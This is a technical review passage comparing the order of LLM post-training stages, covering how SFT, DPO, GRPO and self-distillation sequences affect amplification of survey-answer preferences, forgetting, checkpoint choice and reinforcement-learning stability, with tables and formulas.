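Most published comparisons add, remove or alter a stage without reordering the stages. OpenAI's test of deliberative alignment, for example, changed which stages contained safety data but kept their order. Fewer experiments run the same stages in both orders or start one stage from several checkpoints, and most of these use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

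### DPO and GRPO in both orders

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) on survey questions that divide Americans. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have at most a high school diploma, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions where the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They used half of these questions for training, each in 25 rewordings.

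For each pair of groups, the team built eleven versions of the training data, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. In SFT, the model learned to imitate the answers. For DPO, the team paired the two groups' answers and varied which one was marked as chosen. For GRPO, they picked one group's answer at random each time a question came up, with probabilities set by the groups' shares, and rewarded responses that matched that answer.

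The five paths were SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. The last stage used the mixture under test and every earlier stage used an even mix, so the last stage usually started from a model with no strong leaning.

If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of test questions on which the model gives each group's most common answer, and $p$ is the first group's share of the training data, the agreement and amplification scores are

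$$\mathrm{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}, \qquad \mathrm{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Agr}(p) - p, & p > 0.5 \\ p - \mathrm{Agr}(p), & p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 questions, the model gives the Democratic answer 88 times, the Republican answer 10 times and some other answer twice. Its agreement with Democrats is 88/98, or about 90%, so it amplifies the imbalance by 20 points. The maximum amplification for this mixture is 30 points. The average maximum over the eight mixtures that are neither even nor completely one-sided is 25 points.

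These are the average scores, in points, over the three pairs of groups, for rewordings of the trained questions:

| Path | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | Qwen3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.8 | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.7 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.2 | 12.8 | 8.7 | 12.9 |

The paths that end in GRPO amplified the imbalance least on average, and DPO followed by GRPO had the lowest average overall. For Qwen3, however, the lowest average came from GRPO directly after SFT.

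Liu and colleagues conclude that the order of DPO and GRPO matters, but most of the difference seems to depend on which method trains on the uneven data. Ending with DPO instead of GRPO adds 7.7 points in the two-stage paths and only slightly more, 8.5, in the three-stage paths. A more direct test of order would use the uneven data in both stages.

The team attributes this to DPO making the model confident, which leaves GRPO with little variety to learn from. Confidence here is 1 minus the entropy over the answer options, scaled so that an even spread gives 0. After training on an even mix, confidence was below 0.25 for SFT and about 0.7 for SFT followed by DPO. At the team's sampling temperature of 0.7, a confidence of 0.7 on a two-option question would leave about 88% of GRPO's groups of eight without a training signal, compared with about 31% at a confidence of 0.25. DPO doesn't sample,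 so running GRPO first can't remove its training signal in this way.

The ideal case supports this account. If a share $p$ of the pairs favours one answer, DPO's exact solution multiplies the odds of that answer by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a 60:40 mix and the team's $\beta$ of 0.1, a model that starts at 50:50 would end up giving the majority answer 98% of the time. GRPO had no KL penalty, so at its optimum the model would always give the majority answer. Both methods should therefore score close to the maximum for amplification, and GRPO's low scores mean that it stopped well short of its optimum.

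A low score also doesn't mean that the model expresses a balanced view. After DPO and then GRPO, average confidence stayed above 0.85 for every mixture, so a model with a low score firmly gives one group's answer on some questions and the other group's on the rest.

SFT's score partly reflects how amplification was measured. A model that exactly copied a 70:30 mix of answers on every question would get the maximum score, because the majority answer would always be its most likely one. When the team used the full answer probabilities instead, amplification fell for all five paths, most of all for SFT, but it persisted. It also persisted with two more random seeds. The ranking of paths may change with the measure.

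These experiments are well controlled, since the two three-stage paths used the same questions and the same number of passes. But survey answers are a narrow test. Each response is little more than an option number, and GRPO's reward for the same answer varied randomly between attempts, whereas a maths checker's would not. When the models wrote out reasoning before answering, most of the amplification disappeared, and the scores for the two paths ending in DPO became negative. The results therefore can't show whether DPO hinders later training on maths or code. In Olmo 3's four-way comparison, RLVR produced about the same gain with or without DPO before it.

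### Reversing an opinion the model already has

In a second experiment, Liu's team used SFT to give Llama eleven different leanings, from 0% to 99% agreement with Democrats. The team then tried to bring each model back to an even split by varying the mix of answers in the last training stage. Another round of SFT always worked, with a mix between 40:60 and 60:40. DPO on an even mix left the models close to where they had started, and the models with the strongest leanings needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers.

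The theory explains the difference. SFT pulls the model towards the proportions in the data, regardless of where the model starts. DPO adds to whatever preference its reference policy already has, and an even mix of preference pairs leaves that preference unchanged.

Chains with both DPO and GRPO were harder to reverse. The team repeated the test on the other two models. The table gives the number of starting models, out of eleven, that no final mixture could bring back to an even split.

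| Path | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, then DPO or GRPO | At most 2 each | At most 2 each | At most 2 each |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The longer chains had a harder task because their middle stage also trained on the original opinions, so the last stage had to undo two stages of training instead of one. The effect of order was also inconsistent across models, since ending with GRPO was worse for OLMo 2 and ending with DPO was worse for Qwen3.

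The last stage of training can also hide an earlier political leaning without removing it. The team partly undid the final stage of the Llama models by scaling down the change it had made to the weights. In two-stage models that had leaned Republican after SFT and Democratic after the final stage, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped to the Republican one, compared with 1% in those that had leaned Democratic throughout. Developers who average a finished model with an earlier checkpoint could bring back old behaviour in the same way.

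### Self-distillation before or after GRPO

*PaperGym* (2026) tests both orders of GRPO and on-policy self-distillation on a more open-ended task, answering research questions. In on-policy self-distillation, the model learns from a copy of itself that has privileged information. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 400 training steps for every variant, self-distillation followed by GRPO beat the reverse order and either method alone. That order also performed best at the other model sizes tested.

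The paper attributes this to entropy, which self-distillation raised and GRPO lowered. Another, simpler explanation is that putting self-distillation last ends the run with the stage that overfits, since self-distillation alone peaked at around step 200 and then got worse. Acikgoz and colleagues also got better results from distilling before RLVR than after it, although their teacher was a different model.

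### Two DPO stages with different preferences

Bhandari and colleagues' experiments with two DPO stages in both orders also show which preferences the second stage weakened. The first objective's margin fell in four of the eight runs. The last column below shows how that same margin changed when the team trained the original model on the second objective alone.

| Trained first | Trained second | Change in the first margin | Effect of the second objective alone |
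|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| Verbosity | Coherence | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Coherence | Verbosity | −0.21 | −0.005 |

The largest loss, in the first row, was 69% of the helpfulness margin, but harmlessness training lowers that margin by almost exactly the same amount in a model that never had helpfulness training. The two objectives conflict in this dataset, and their effects add up as they would in the ideal case. The losses in the second and third rows are smaller than expected from that conflict. Only coherence had a loss that the second objective didn't cause on its own, so it is the clearest case of a later stage disturbing something unrelated.

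In the other four runs, the margin for the first preference rose, and in three of them that preference clearly grew stronger. On UltraFeedback, honesty training raised the earlier instruction-following margin from 8.2 to 15.1, and in the reverse order, instruction-following training raised the honesty margin from 5.3 to 13.1. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training raised the earlier harmlessness margin from 14.1 to 16.9. In the fourth run, which reversed that order, harmlessness training raised the average helpfulness margin, but fewer pairs than before showed an improvement over the original model, which the team counts as a loss of helpfulness. Whether a second DPO stage harms the first preference therefore seems to depend largely on whether the two stages' pairs reward similar behaviour.

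Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the gradients conflicted. At several points in the second stage, they compared the direction of the current update with the direction that would improve the first objective. The average cosine between them stayed between −0.007 and 0.028, where −1 means directly opposed and 0 means unrelated. They take this as evidence that direct opposition is not the main cause of the losses.

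That inference is weak because two random directions among the roughly 84 million trained parameters would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude, so even −0.007 could be a real conflict. Small conflicts can also build up over hundreds of updates. Harmlessness training alone lowered the helpfulness margin, so its updates must have worked against helpfulness somehow.

Both orders used the same pairs and one pass per stage, so data and computation matched. The single random seed is the main weakness.

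### One joint run instead of two stages

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that developers shouldn't run SFT and preference training one after the other, because nothing in the second stage's data maintains what the first stage taught. They prove that sequential training gives a worse trade-off between the goals of the two stages, and they propose a joint method that did better in their experiments with similar compute.

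A toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how a sequence can fall short. Let the SFT and preference losses be

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = 4a^2 + b^2, \qquad L_{\text{pref}} = 4(1-a)^2 + (1-b)^2$$

SFT ends at $a = b = 0$, where the SFT loss is 0 and the preference loss is 5. Running preference training to the end then moves both parameters to 1, where the SFT loss is 5 and the preference loss is 0. Training on the sum of the losses settles at $a = b = 0.5$, where the total is 2.5 instead of 5.

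Stopping the second stage early helps but doesn't reach the best compromise, because preference training closes the gap in $a$ four times as fast as the gap in $b$. The lowest total along its path is about 2.72. A developer who runs the stages in sequence can tune when to stop, but a joint run can reach points that the sequence doesn't reach.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), in its review of earlier work, rates the forgetting that Fernando and colleagues found as low, at about 2% on MMLU. Several pipelines already use elements of joint training. Llama 3's, for example, added an SFT term to the DPO loss. A fully joint run, however, can't use preference pairs sampled from the finished SFT model.

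Mixing can also help within a single SFT stage. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model to run Python code while solving maths problems. After SFT on tool-use examples alone, its accuracy without tools on BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems, fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model kept writing programs it couldn't run and making up their output. With ordinary reasoning examples mixed into the data, accuracy fell only to 49.0%, and accuracy with tools was about the same as before.

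### The SFT checkpoint with the best score

Developers who keep SFT and reinforcement learning separate have to choose which SFT checkpoint to start reinforcement learning from, and the obvious choice is the one with the highest score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* by changing only the SFT loss. Every variant was trained on the same set of about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles from Qwen3 8B, and then with the same GRPO procedure.

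The rankings before and after GRPO differed considerably. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the best SFT score came from a loss that trains only on tokens to which the model already gives a fairly high probability. After GRPO, the model trained with this loss scored lowest, below the one trained with ordinary SFT. Pass@k with a large k and majority-vote accuracy didn't reliably predict the final ranking either. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on pass@k, even though it was more informative than entropy for Olmo 3.

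Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch between the model that wrote the SFT data and the model in training. A demonstration may begin in a way that its author can finish but the student usually can't. SFT teaches the student to write that opening, and reinforcement learning then finds it continuing in some other way. Their method, PEAR, gives each token a weight that depends on what follows it:

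$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the model that wrote the demonstration, $T$ is the demonstration's length in tokens, and $\gamma$ is a discount just below 1. The weight multiplies the token's ordinary SFT loss.

Suppose a demonstration solves 17 × 24 by first computing 17 × 25 and then subtracting 17. If, after the first step, its author would finish it in the same words with probability 0.72 and the student would do so with probability 0.09, the opening gets a weight of 0.09/0.72, or about 0.125. SFT then puts only an eighth as much emphasis on that opening, because the student would rarely complete it that way. In practice, the method limits how much any one token can change the weight.

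The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks after the same GRPO training.

| Model | Ordinary SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28% | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B base | 39% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B base | 35% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 14% | 39% |

A typical gain is about 5 points. The 25-point gain in the last row is measured against a low baseline, since ordinary SFT followed by GRPO left that model at only 1% on AIME 2024. SFT had probably damaged a model that could already reason, and PEAR mostly avoided the damage. Weighting each token by its own probability ratio, without considering later tokens, did worse than ordinary SFT on three of four Qwen3 sizes.

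The comparison holds the data and the GRPO procedure fixed, and PEAR adds only the computation of the probabilities. Each accuracy is an average over 64 answers per problem, which makes the scores precise for these particular models but doesn't measure how much they would vary between training runs. PEAR may also work poorly for SFT meant to teach something unfamiliar, since it gives the least weight to text the student is unlikely to generate.

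### How long to run SFT before reinforcement learning

Cheng and colleagues kept the SFT loss the same and varied the number of passes through the data. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on the tool-use examples and started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints saved after 1, 8 and 16 passes.

After one pass, the model called the tool often but with little benefit, and reinforcement learning collapsed. After eight passes, it used the tool well and reinforcement learning was stable. The 16-pass checkpoint answered more problems correctly on the first attempt than the eight-pass one, but reinforcement learning from it also collapsed.

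The team traced the second collapse to slightly different probabilities that two programs assigned to the same token. Developers usually generate samples with a fast inference program and compute updates with a separate training program. PPO and GRPO both rely on probability ratios, so these differences distort the updates. The gap was about five times as large for the 16-pass checkpoint as for the eight-pass one. Cheng and colleagues think the extra passes had overfitted the model to its teacher, which made it more likely to produce very improbable tokens after reading the tool's output.

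A developer could not detect this failure from entropy alone, so they need to compare the two programs' probabilities before a long run. The collapse might also depend on the reinforcement learning setup. In a separate test, making four updates from each batch of samples caused a collapse, but training was stable with one. The experiment deliberately varied the amount of SFT computation across the three checkpoints and kept the SFT data the same.

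The team recommends choosing the checkpoint by pass@k and response length. This worked for its own model, but Zhang's results suggest that choosing by pass@k won't always give the right one. A safer method is to run reinforcement learning briefly from several checkpoints and compare the results, as Aphale and Liu's experiments with overlong SFT also suggest.

### How long to run SFT before DPO

DPO doesn't need the model to explore, so it may tolerate more SFT than GRPO does. Feng and Yang (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, a 2019 model, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing.

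| Training | Passes up to the best checkpoint | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 7 | 89.46% |
| SFT only | 9 | 89.87% |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 12 | 89.77% |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 14 | 90.05% |

Starting DPO later gave slightly better results, but that model also had the most training, and the team ran each setting only once. The preference pairs contrasted the right label with the wrong one, so DPO had no information that SFT lacked. The result has little bearing on large models, whose preference data usually add new information.

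In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) provide a more useful comparison because they ran both DPO and GRPO from checkpoints with different amounts of SFT. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find security flaws in C and C++ code. The model scored a point only if it identified the flaw in a piece of code and recognised that the repaired version no longer had it.

More SFT consistently helped DPO. The final score was 34.9% higher, in relative terms, after five passes of SFT than after one. For ORPO, a related method that combines SFT and preference training in one loss, the gain was 14.5%. The preference pairs for DPO came from the SFT model's own answers, so the better starting model may also have supplied better pairs.

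GRPO needed some SFT first but did worse after too much. Its final score was 9.1% lower, in relative terms, when it started from the checkpoint with five passes of SFT rather than three. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts also fell sharply, which fits the idea that long SFT narrows the range of solutions the model generates.

The best GRPO model still scored 21.1%, against 16.9% for the best DPO model and 14.9% for SFT alone, but GRPO took about 384 GPU-hours, while all the SFT and preference runs together took about 16. Li and colleagues averaged over eight attempts at each problem, which reduces noise in the evaluation but not in the training. A 9.1% relative difference between two GRPO scores near 20% is only about 2 points, so the comparison would be worth repeating with more seeds.

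The two results conflict for a chain of SFT, DPO and GRPO, because the SFT checkpoint that suits DPO may be too heavily trained for GRPO. Li and colleagues used DPO and GRPO as alternatives, so their experiments don't show whether a DPO stage between SFT and GRPO would restore some of the lost variety or reduce it further.
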